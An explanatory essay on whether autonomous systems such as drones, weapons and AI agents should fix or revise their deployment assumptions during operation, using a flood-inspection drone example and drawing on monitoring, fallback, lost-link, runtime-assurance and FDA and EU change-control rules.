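# Fixing or Revising an Autonomous System's Deployment Assumptions When Orders, Priorities or Sensor Data Change

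## What an autonomous system takes for granted when it is deployed

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works toward a goal for a time without a person steering each step. Examples include robotaxis, planetary rovers, some weapons, and AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. "Autonomy" covers two abilities that people often confuse. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls them self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) builds its definition on the same pair. A machine can have one without the other. NASA let its early Mars rovers do much less on their own than they were capable of, and had a large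 team of engineers direct them closely, because so much would have been lost if they failed. The opposite mistake is to let a machine direct itself in a situation it can't handle.

Whether a task is beyond a machine's abilities depends on where the machine is and what people want from it. A home thermostat runs itself well in a house but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that every designer works from a set of assumptions, goals and boundary conditions, and in most cases fixes the goals as firmly as the rest. The resulting system may perform very well within those limits and fail badly when the context changes.

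A deployment assumption is anything people treat as true or settled when they send a system out, and that its approval or plan depends on. Some of these assumptions turn out to be wrong, or become wrong, while the system is running. Locking in an assumption means keeping it until the task ends or the system stops, while revising it means changing it during operation.

Suppose a county flood team sends a drone to photograph a bridge standing in floodwater so that engineers can judge whether it will carry ambulances. The plan assumes that nobody is below the flight path and that the radio link to the team's van will hold for the whole flight.

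### Four kinds of assumption

Besides those two facts about the surroundings, the plan assumes a ranking of goals, a set of permissions and a person who may give orders. Taking pictures of the bridge piers comes first, saving battery comes second, and searching for people is not on the list. The drone may fly in a corridor around the bridge, no lower than thirty metres. The operator in the van gives the orders. An operator is the person who supervises or can instruct a system while it runs.

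A camera can detect that a fact has changed, but no sensor can detect that photographs are no longer the top priority, or that a fire chief on the far bank may now command the drone. People decide those matters, so the system has to be told about them and needs some reason to accept what it is told.

Engineering research has concentrated on factual assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling and verifying machines that combine software with physical parts. They define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. For example, an engineer might prove that a model of the drone never comes within five metres of the bridge. If the assumptions are true of the real drone when it flies, the proof applies to it too. If one of them is false, the drone may still be safe, but the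 proof is no longer a reason to believe so.

More than half of the assumptions in the survey (53.8%) concerned the mathematical model. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and Li and colleagues found that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated even where a safety guarantee plainly depends on what the machine can detect. None of their fourteen labels covers the ranking of goals, permissions or the right to give orders. The nearest labels cover human behaviour and faults or forged signals. Part of that gap comes from the survey's scope, which excluded research on human-machine interaction and security. Even so, the assumptions that engineers know best how to write down and check are largely about the physical world, and an order or a change of priority often invalidates assumptions of other kinds.

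### The operational design domain and the fallback

Engineers usually record the factual assumptions as an operational design domain, which states the conditions, such as place, weather and time, in which a system is designed to work. For the drone, these might be daylight, wind below ten metres per second and a distance of no more than two kilometres from the van. Users often take equipment outside such limits. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle built for American roads with full pavement markings that the military later needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left, or on roads with no markings.

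Under guidance from the University of York, developers of self-driving vehicles should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver. The component that does the detecting is a monitor, which checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. A false alarm is a monitor's report of a failure that has not happened. A fallback is the action the system takes when it can no longer rely on its assumptions, such as stopping, returning or waiting. Standardland's glossary of standards gives two triggers for fallback in driving, a breach of the design domain or a failure in the driving system that affects its performance.

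A fallback carries its own risks. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) described several ways a driverless car might end up stopped in a live traffic lane. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road, even a perfect driving system could do no better. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may stop in the lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, even though it is otherwise able to drive there. The Center would count the stop after the deer collision as a failure of the driving system, even if stopping was the best remaining option, because no system could fail a standard that accepted whatever state it reached.

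Official wording has started to reflect this. The state a car should reach has usually been called a "minimal risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, in *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, lists a change to one table of a draft global rule on automated driving that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim. The flood team faces the same difficulty with its drone, which uses up battery over whatever is below if it hovers and may end up in the river if it lands.

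### People in, on and out of the loop

How much a fallback must do depends on whether someone is there to take over. With a human in the loop, a person's judgment is part of the operation, as when a pilot flies an aircraft remotely or a commander approves each recommendation. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person supervises. The Department of Defense gives the example of someone who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down if something looks wrong. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without oversight or input.

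These labels describe how a system is operating at a given moment better than they describe the system as a whole. The same guidebook describes an autonomous vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, calls a remote operator to steer it through the one-lane section, and then drives on alone. The level of human control changes within one trip, and testers also have to examine the transitions, including what happens if no operator answers the vehicle's call.

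A person on the loop also has less control than it may appear. The warehouse supervisor can stop the robots, but stopping them does not correct a map that shows a blocked aisle as open. Mediation is a stronger role, in which a person decides whether new information or a new order should change what the system assumes. An emergency stop button does not let a person make that decision, and the US directive on autonomous weapons classes a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it.

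### Three changes over the bridge

Three things now happen to the flood team's plan. They are easiest to take separately, with the drone still at the bridge.

Suppose a drone inspecting a bridge is ordered to inspect a levee three kilometres upstream instead. If its task is locked in, it keeps photographing the bridge piers, and the levee may give way with nobody watching. The advantage of locking the task is that the drone would also ignore a forged order. If the drone can revise its task, it flies upstream, which can go wrong even when the order is genuine. The team checked that the ground was empty near the bridge, but not near the levee. The radio link was good at the bridge, but the valley bends before the levee and may block the signal. The levee is also outside the two-kilometre limit. The order explicitly changes only the task, but it also undermines these three other assumptions,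 which stay out of date if the software updates only the destination.

Suppose instead that people are missing, and the operator tells the drone that finding survivors matters more than inspecting the bridge. If the ranking of priorities is locked, the drone keeps filming the piers and the engineers get their pictures, but it misses someone on a nearby roof. If the ranking is revised, the drone leaves to search the banks, and the county may end up sending ambulances across a bridge that no one has inspected. A search also works better from low down, but the thirty-metre minimum came from a plan that didn't involve looking for anyone. The message announcing the new priority may well not mention height, leaving it unclear whether the drone may fly lower.

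Finally, the camera shows what looks like forty people on the east bank, directly under the flight path. If the drone's assumptions are locked in and it has no monitor, it keeps flying over the crowd, and a motor failure could kill someone. With a monitor, the assumption that nobody is below stays as the team wrote it, but the monitor reports that the assumption has failed and the drone goes home. This design is cautious, but if the crowd turns out to be floating timber, the county has lost its survey to a false alarm. A drone that revises its assumptions would record people on the east bank, shift its route to the west side and keep taking pictures. That would be a mistake if the camera has missed people on the west bank too, and nothing on board is likely to catch it, because the new assumption came from the same camera.

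The cases also interact. Seeing forty people on a riverbank is a reason to go closer if finding survivors has already become the priority, and a reason to leave if it has not. The right response therefore depends on an assumption about priorities that the system cannot check with its camera.

### Revising an assumption is different from retraining

When the drone moves its route to the west bank, its software stays the same. It still recognises people in images with the program the team tested, and the next flight can begin from the original assumption that nobody is below. Retraining or updating that program would change every later flight.

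*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes one way a robot can revise its assumptions without learning or a change to its software. The designer writes the task in formal logic, together with assumptions about how the surroundings can behave, and a planning tool generates a strategy from both. While the robot follows that strategy, a monitor checks at every time step whether anything has violated the assumptions. If so, the software loosens the broken assumptions just enough to allow what happened, repairs the task if it can, and lets the robot resume from where it is.

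The Department of Defense uses the term "dynamic learning" for learning that continues during deployment, and contrasts it with "frozen" software, which stops learning once its initial training ends. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it would affect how the vehicle treats every other patch of brown ground. Test results for such a system apply only to the version tested. In the worst case, later adaptation replaces nearly all of the original training, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

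A rule that forbids learning in the field doesn't settle whether a system can revise its assumptions. Frozen software can still replace one assumption with another if its developers built in that ability. Testers then have to check how the software revises its assumptions as well as how it flies.

### Predictable to whom?

People who prefer fixed assumptions often give predictability as their reason. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) states the common view that AI should do what we expect, and for intelligible reasons. Predictability here means how well the people responsible for a system, or those near it, can foresee what it will do. These people are in very different positions and do not all have the same information.

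A commander knows the mission's purpose and which orders have gone out, and so considers a drone predictable if it goes where it is ordered. A tester has only the record of past trials and wants behaviour in the field to match it. This is hard to ensure even when nothing changes, because tests can only sample the conditions a system might face. The Department of Defense estimates that a single autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to repeat their test performance in real use, and that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Each assumption a system can revise adds to the combinations the tester has to sample.

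A bystander hasn't seen the orders or the test results, and can judge only from what they can see the machine doing and how similar machines usually behave. For road vehicles the obvious comparison is a human driver, but there is no such familiar model for drones over a flood. UN News (2026) reported that a draft UN regulation on automated driving would require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

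A claim that locking in a system's assumptions makes it more predictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting the system. When the drone turns toward the levee, it does what the commander expected but leaves the conditions in which the tester measured it. A family sheltering by the levee, whom nobody warned, doesn't know why it is there. If the drone had stayed at the bridge, it would have met the tester's expectations but disobeyed the commander. In war, an enemy also tries to predict the system, and the Department of Defense suggests that systems able to learn in the field could therefore gain a significant advantage over static ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the more general point that anticipating everything a system will do is not always necessary or practical.

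There are four positions on what should happen at the bridge. The first fixes the assumptions before deployment, so the drone flies the mission the team approved or falls back. The second allows only changes approved in advance, so the drone may switch to a levee route the team tested before launch but may not invent one. The third leaves every change to a person, who looks at the picture of the crowd and decides what the drone should now assume. The fourth lets the drone revise its own assumptions as orders and sensor data come in.

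## The case for fixing assumptions before deployment

People who would lock in the flood drone's assumptions still allow it a monitor and a fallback, but they don't allow it to replace one assumption with another and carry on with the job. Their four arguments concern testing, responsibility, the people nearby and deception. The arguments have different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

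### Tests cover only what the testers tried

The evidence that a system is safe comes largely from trials, which show how it behaves in conditions like those tested. A system that revises its assumptions will sometimes do things that nobody tested, so the evidence on which people approved it may not cover what it does.

More testing can't solve this, because testers can't get through all the possibilities. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. What an advanced system does depends on its current sensor inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the actions open to it. The combinations multiply so fast that nobody could test even a representative sample, a problem engineers call state-space explosion.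 Suppose the flood team lets its drone revise four assumptions, each of which can take five values. That makes 5⁴, or 625, versions of the plan to test, instead of the one there would be with all four fixed, before anyone has varied the wind, the light or the scene in front of the camera.

Testers can't rely on statistical sampling either. A sample supports a conclusion only if they know roughly how often each situation will come up in use, and Sparrow and colleagues expect this to be unknown for autonomous systems even when there is no enemy. The systems also respond very unevenly to changes in their inputs, so good results in two similar situations don't guarantee a good result in between. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out, because to be 95% confident that fewer than one flight in a million ends in catastrophe, a team would need about three million flights without one, all typical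 of later use. The military already has this problem with explosives. No practical test programme could confirm that their chance of catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million, so it fields them once analysis has put the chance that low.

By contrast, the paper treats anti-lock brakes as easy to test, because the software mostly compares a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Systems that modify themselves after fielding are at the other extreme, since it is hard even to predict what states they might reach. Locking in assumptions makes a system easier to test, though not as easy as the brakes. The drone's camera still takes in the whole valley, so its image software can still encounter a scene that nobody tested.

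But if people gather below and the drone keeps to its plan, it is behaving as it did in the tests under conditions that were not tested. The test results can then no longer be relied on, just as a proof no longer establishes its conclusion when one of its assumptions is false. So the argument supports a drone that goes home when an assumption fails much better than it supports one that flies on.

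### Who answers for a system nobody is watching

Another argument for fixing assumptions is that it makes it easier to hold a person responsible for harm the system causes. On a common philosophical account, a person is morally responsible for a harm only if they acted freely, had enough knowledge and ability, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. If a system can revise its own assumptions, the person who deployed it may not be able to foresee what it will do. Fixing the assumptions keeps the system's behavior within what that person considered.

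Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, considers the hardest case, a weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch with no one able to override it. Critics such as Human Rights Watch want people to control each individual attack. Wood replies that this standard would also forbid anti-missile defences that armed forces have long used. People control many things without supervising them. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature all day, though the device does the adjusting. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, meaningful control requires a person only in the policy loop.

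That person can limit what the weapon does in several ways. Hardware sets the outer limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Within those limits, they can choose the time and place of the attack and set the targeting parameters, which specify what the weapon's sensors must detect before it fires. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The person deploying it can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They can also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles the weapon must never attack.

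If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that control was never lost. The person who launched it knew that such a mistake was possible and accepted the risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from. Control of this kind requires competence, because a person who doesn't understand the weapon's weaknesses can't set sensible limits. It also rules out weapons that learn in the field. Wood adds that showing autonomous weapons can be under control is not an argument for using them, because that decision also depends on the law of armed conflict.

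Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College similarly argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that the debate has focused on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and neglected the judgment that comes before. Deveraux proposes trained planners, a commander with clear authority, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter test of control, under which a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A system with locked-in assumptions will often fail this test. Wood responds with the example of a smart thermostat that its owner can set only in the early morning. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit and the room will be too cold for him, but the owner forgets to allow for this and the colleague suffers.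 Wood concludes that the owner had control and used it badly.

That seems right if the visit was in the diary. But suppose the colleague decides to come at noon, hours after the last chance to change the setting. The owner had no reason to expect him, so isn't to blame by the standard of foreseeability. Wood's argument therefore works well for failures of a known kind, such as bulldozers mistaken for tanks. It is much weaker for changes that nobody could have foreseen, which are the ones that most often make people wish the system could adapt.

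### Advance control directives

If responsibility depends on what a commander considered beforehand, a record of those considerations would help. S. Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises what a system may do during a period when people can't intervene. Some systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for a person to follow, and others, such as long-range undersea vessels, do so little for so long that nobody could keep paying attention. In both cases, commanders have to think carefully beforehand. They would rehearse in simulation, with fast operations slowed down and slow ones sped up, until they could judge each decision at a human pace.

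The finished directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the machine to keep records for review. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots sent into tunnels to find trapped miners.

The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s, mainly so that people could refuse treatment near the end of life. Like a patient, a commander must be well informed for a directive to be valid, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information would not be fully responsible for the result.

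Devitt acknowledges that the comparison also exposes a weakness. Medical directives have shown some use, for instance with dementia patients, but extensive evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life are complicated and shift quickly as the patient's condition changes, and few advance conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. A patient who refused a ventilator while imagining a long decline may instead have an infection that would clear up in a week. It is then hard to say whether following the directive respects the patient's wishes.

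Devitt's answer is that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to functions that people are able to plan for. That helps, but a medical directive goes to relatives and doctors, who can see when the situation isn't the one the patient had in mind. Nobody can make that check for a system that is out of contact. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the authorised response, and it can't reconsider the agreement. The commander must also have decided in advance what the system should do if none of the scenarios fits.

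### What other people can expect

People near an autonomous system need to know what it will do next so they can keep themselves and others out of its way. If the system changes its plan without notifying them, they may respond to the old one. A fixed plan avoids this, provided they know it.

Civil aviation relies on this reasoning when a drone's pilot loses contact with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this a lost link, and under its definition the aircraft will then "perform a predictable or planned maneuver". CFI Notebook, a pilot-training site, says the plan should include a route, altitudes, points to circle, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft.

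*Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of a standing order that the FAA (2026) last changed in July, gives controllers instructions for handling a lost link. The aircraft's flight management system stores the lost-link procedure, which is tied to the flight plan. When the link fails, the aircraft may transmit code 7400, which appears on the controller's display. The controller finds the procedure in the aircraft's certificate or waiver and coordinates with others as needed so that the aircraft can carry it out. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller follows the order's chapter on emergencies.

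A fixed route helps controllers only if they can find it in time. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, an older student project, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones less predictable for controllers even though each aircraft was following a plan. In 2019, FAA researchers recommended that controllers have the lost-link information within two minutes and that the route include no turns for at least four minutes after they receive it. In a separate simulation, FAA researchers presented lost-link routes as modified versions of existing flight procedures, and participants rated them effective.

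Lost-link procedures are good evidence that a fixed plan can help other people, but they work because those people can still adapt. The drone holds its course while the controller moves other aircraft. A proposed US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require operators to have procedures for lost communications, according to Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye 'Beyond Visual Line of Sight' Drone Operations Rule*. It would also rely on other pilots to adapt, since crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under government review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline.

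### A system that takes no orders can't take a forged one

The simplest argument for fixing assumptions before deployment is that it helps protect against deception. An attacker can misuse a system after launch by sending it a false order or priority only if the system accepts changes to its assumptions. Deveraux notes that the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for technical safeguards against hacking. Fixing the assumptions is an unusually strong safeguard because the software never has to determine whether a message is genuine.

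This protection covers orders, permissions and priorities much better than it covers facts. An enemy who knows that Wood's anti-tank weapon attacks loud, heavy objects with a certain radar profile can build a decoy that fits, and the weapon will waste ammunition on it even though nobody has changed its rules. An attacker can also exploit a fallback by jamming a drone's radio link, which sends the aircraft along its set route without a forged command. And if false information got in before launch, fixing the assumptions prevents the system from correcting it afterward.

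The price, as with the order to inspect the levee, is that a locked drone ignores genuine orders too.

### Predictable and wrong

The main objection to locking in an assumption is that it can become false, and the system then does harm while behaving exactly as everyone expected. Suppose the flood team's drone loses its link at the bridge. Its set route home crosses the east bank, which was empty at take-off and now has forty people on it. The operator knows where the drone will be at each moment but cannot change its route. An air traffic controller could use that knowledge to move other aircraft out of the way, but nobody can move forty stranded people in a minute and a half.

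Human armies have had the same trouble with detailed plans. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, the British used a detailed plan divided into phases, rather than orders that gave subordinates an aim and let them choose the method. Devitt, citing a history of the battle, says this approach nearly led to disaster and concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. That need is hard to reconcile with a directive the system can't depart from.

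Deploying many machines can make the problem worse. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly all at once. If a county launches twenty drones that share a false assumption about where people are, all twenty may fly over a crowd.

A monitor and a fallback reduce the danger, and a defender of fixed assumptions should insist on both. But they help only if the monitor detects the change and the fallback is safe in the new circumstances. Here the fallback is the route home, which has become dangerous.

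### Short missions and small areas

Defenders also reply that limiting how long and where a system operates gives its assumptions less chance to go wrong. Wood says that responsible use requires narrow limits on both time and area, and that precautions should increase as the target gets further away in distance or time. A team can enforce the limits with an expiry time or a geofence, a boundary the software won't let the drone cross.

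Suppose something important changes at random under the drone's flight path, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one change is about 3% during a twenty-minute flight and 63% during a ten-hour one. If changes are equally likely everywhere, halving the area the drone flies over would roughly halve the 3% chance.

But the relevant period starts when someone last checked the assumption, which may be well before take-off. If the team surveyed the bank six hours before a twenty-minute flight, the chance that something has changed by the time the drone lands is about 47%. Changes in a flood also don't arrive at a steady rate, because the same rising water that makes the county send a drone drives people onto the banks. Wood concedes that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact. A short flight also doesn't help if an assumption was false from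 the start, such as a belief that local farmers never work at night.

Restricting a system to a small area also does little to prevent changes in orders and priorities, because the people who make those changes may be reacting to something miles away. The drone can stay within two hundred metres of the bridge for ten minutes and still do the wrong job because the levee upstream has started to leak.

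Some systems can't work within such limits. An anti-tank mine occupies very little ground, but it may still be there after the war, when the next heavy vehicle to drive over it could be a tractor. A vessel on undersea surveillance has to stay out for a long time to be useful. The flood team can revise its assumptions between flights, because it can bring its drone back every twenty minutes, look at the pictures and approve a new plan. The vessel's commander has to decide before the vessel leaves which changes it is likely to meet and what it may do about each.

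## The case for allowing only changes approved in advance

On this view, the commander of the undersea vessel should write those decisions down as rules before departure. The system may then change its assumptions while it is running, but not the rules for changing them. Each rule pairs a trigger, such as an order or a sensor reading, with the change the system may make. If something happens that the rules don't cover, the system uses a fallback.

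Before take-off, the flood team could check that the ground at the levee is empty, find a height from which the radio signal gets round the bend in the valley, and raise the distance limit for that route alone. It would store all of this as one approved plan. When the order comes, the drone loads the whole plan, which updates together all the assumptions that changing only the destination would leave out of date. A forged order also does less damage, because it can only send the drone along a route the team has already approved.

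Allowing only approved changes also makes testing more manageable. If the team approves a bridge plan, a levee plan and a search plan, it has to test three plans and the six possible switches between them, instead of the 625 versions possible when the drone can revise four assumptions freely.

### Expiry times, geofences, branches and last-moment checks

Many rules of this kind appear in a checklist from CNA, a federally funded research centre that works for the US Navy. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) set out what people should consider before transferring a decision to a machine. They read almost 200 documents rather than asking experts to propose categories. The documents included military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, work on self-driving cars and papers from groups that want autonomous weapons banned, and yielded 4,641 concerns.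 The researchers then removed duplicates and any concerns that didn't arise from autonomy, weren't legal or ethical, or couldn't be measured or tested. They phrased the remaining 565 as questions, sorted them into 13 groups and asked defence specialists to comment.

The 13 groups, which Stumborg and colleagues call dimensions, are shared terminology, legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, the need for autonomy, command and control, people and objects protected from attack, records from before operation, records from during operation, human-machine teaming, testing, training, mission duration and geographic extent, and civil and natural rights. The questions are meant to prompt judgement, and a commander who has to answer "no" may decide to accept the risk. Stumborg and colleagues neither ranked nor endorsed the concerns, and some conflict because they come from people who disagree.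 The list is good evidence of which safeguards people have thought of, but it doesn't show how well any of them works.

The simplest safeguard is an expiry time. One question is whether an operator's choice of targets expires during the mission, with an alert to select and verify new ones. In the flood, the team's finding that the east bank is empty could also expire. If people arrive on the bank at random, once every ten hours on average, and the team accepts a 5% chance that its finding is out of date, the finding should expire about 31 minutes after the survey (10 hours × −ln 0.95). If rising water brings people once an hour instead, the limit falls to about three minutes, so the team needs a fair estimate of the arrival rate before it sets the expiry time.

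A geofence limits where a system may operate, just as an expiry time limits how long. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system's autonomous functions switch off if it leaves its authorised area, and whether the actions open to it can vary with location. A commander might also divide a large area into smaller ones with uniform conditions and send a separately programmed machine to each. A harder case arises when a target leaves the area after an operator has verified it there. The weapon may be able to hit the target without crossing the boundary, but the operator's approval may have depended on where the target was. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the weapon must stop in that case.

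If-then branches allow responses other than switching off. For a loss of control, the CNA list includes carrying on with the last instruction if that is the safest option, holding course, returning to base, calling for help over a channel that may not be secure, and self-destruction. People set the criteria in advance, as they do in a drone's lost-link procedure. Rules can conflict when two conditions hold at once. One rule might send the flood drone home when its battery runs low, while another keeps it away from any bank with people on it. If the way home crosses the east bank, the team must already have decided which rule takes priority. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, so even a short list of rules can contain conflicts nobody has noticed.

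As a last safeguard, the system stores the planning factors from the start of the mission, senses the same conditions just before it acts, and aborts if they differ. The team has to specify how big a difference matters, since two wind readings are rarely identical. Suppose the drone is about to drop a rope to someone on a roof, and the plan assumes wind below ten metres per second and nobody in the water underneath. The drone measures the wind and checks the water a second before release, and does not release the rope if either assumption has failed.

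Such a check works better for an action that happens at a single moment, like a drop or a shot, than for a continuous one, like flying along a riverbank. It also misses changes in orders and priorities, which no sensor can detect.

Stumborg and colleagues also ask about learning during operations, mostly as a threat to command and control. Their questions include whether the designers have prohibited the system from learning new behaviour once it is making its own decisions, whether it consults the operator before changing its behaviour, and whether only the people accountable for it can authorise changes to its configuration. A compromise, suggested in one of their questions, is to let the system keep learning but not act on the results until a person has evaluated them. A drone might find that a certain ripple usually means debris under the water, and store that finding for the team to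 review after landing. The test results would stay valid, but the flood might be over before anyone could use what the drone had learned.

### A simple controller in reserve

Under runtime assurance, engineers specify what must never happen and leave the system free to do anything else, so they don't need to list permitted changes. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software safely while it was running.

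In this design, the machine is normally run by a complex controller that may be too complicated to verify. Engineers have verified a simpler backup controller, which can do less but can always keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine is in a known set of states. A decision module checks at short intervals whether the machine would still be in that set at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime. If the machine might leave that set, the module immediately gives control to the simple controller.

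Suppose the drone must stay at least five metres from the bridge and is flying straight at it at 6 metres per second. The simple controller can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and the decision module checks every half second. At worst, the complex controller accelerates toward the bridge at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The drone would cover 3.375 metres in that time and reach 7.5 metres per second. It would then need 7.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 9.375 metres to stop. The module can therefore leave the complex controller in charge only if the drone is at least 17.75 metres from the bridge (5 + 3.375 + 9.375).

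The guarantee would still hold if the complex controller changed its route, its map or its estimate of who is on the riverbank, but it depends on how well the drone can brake. If a tailwind halved the braking, a drone that had just passed the check could need 18.75 metres to stop with only about 14 left, and it would hit the bridge. Runtime assurance greatly reduces the number of assumptions that must stay true, but the remaining ones have to hold in conditions the team didn't expect.

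Engineers also have to define the boundary in measurable terms, such as distance, speed or height. A drone can photograph the wrong bridge without crossing such a boundary, so runtime assurance protects against collisions much better than against doing the wrong job. A team worried about orders and priorities still needs approved branches.

Developers can combine fixing assumptions with revising them. For Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. One template covers a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. Another covers adaptation over time and calls for an argument that the agreed changes are adequate and that engineers will implement and deploy them correctly.

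### Change plans for medical devices and AI products

Regulators have adopted advance approval for software updates. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which covers devices in general, traces the legal basis to a law of December 2022. The current guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

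In the plan, the maker first describes the specific modifications it intends to make. A modification protocol then sets out how the maker will develop, validate and implement them. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides this protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Finally, in an impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. Only changes the plan covers are exempt from new submissions, as the law firm Ballard Spahr notes in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

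The EU's AI Act contains a narrower version of advance approval. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that has already passed a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system. A provider can therefore get advance approval for changes to how a system works, but apparently not for a change to its intended purpose.

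That wording dates from 2024. According to a notice on the European Commission's official web version, *Article 43*, the displayed text is out of date because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the article. The obligations for high-risk systems will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

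Many robots will fall outside Article 43. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must add comparable safety requirements to machinery law, but it does not have to carry over Article 43. The meaning of "substantial" was also still unsettled in June 2026. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared that month, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the term.

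The American and European rules govern changes to a product, not changes during a task. A ventilator's maker might use a change plan to release retrained software, but that plan doesn't determine what the ventilator does if a patient gets worse. When the flood drone switches to its levee plan, its software stays the same, so a regulator has no modification to approve.

The FDA's format would still suit a mission plan. The flood team could describe the switch to the levee, state the conditions for it (a strong radio signal and a recent survey of the ground) and assess its impact, which is that nobody will be watching the bridge. But a manufacturer can evaluate an update for weeks and withhold it if the results are poor. A drone that must choose a branch within seconds can't test the branch first, so the team has to do all the testing before take-off, under conditions that may differ from those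 in which the drone makes the switch.

### Restricting freely, widening only with approval

A stricter form of advance approval lets the system restrict its own permissions automatically but requires a person's approval to widen them. If A is the set of actions open to the drone before an automatic change, and B is the set after it, then B must lie within A.

The rule makes sense when one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. If the drone avoids the east bank by mistake, the county loses some photographs, but if it mistakenly flies ten metres above the people there, someone could die. The rule also limits what an attacker can do with false information, which could still stop the drone but couldn't give it new permissions.

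Some of the CNA questions fit this pattern, such as whether people can reduce a system's autonomy when enemy action, the environment or a malfunction raises the risk, and whether a human operator can increase it if a longer mission or wider area would make things safer. But Stumborg and colleagues also include a "soft" switch, which disables autonomous functions and can restore them when the system detects predetermined conditions. That breaks the strict rule, because the system regains permissions without anyone approving the change at that moment. A looser rule would allow it if the system never exceeds the permissions people gave it at the start.

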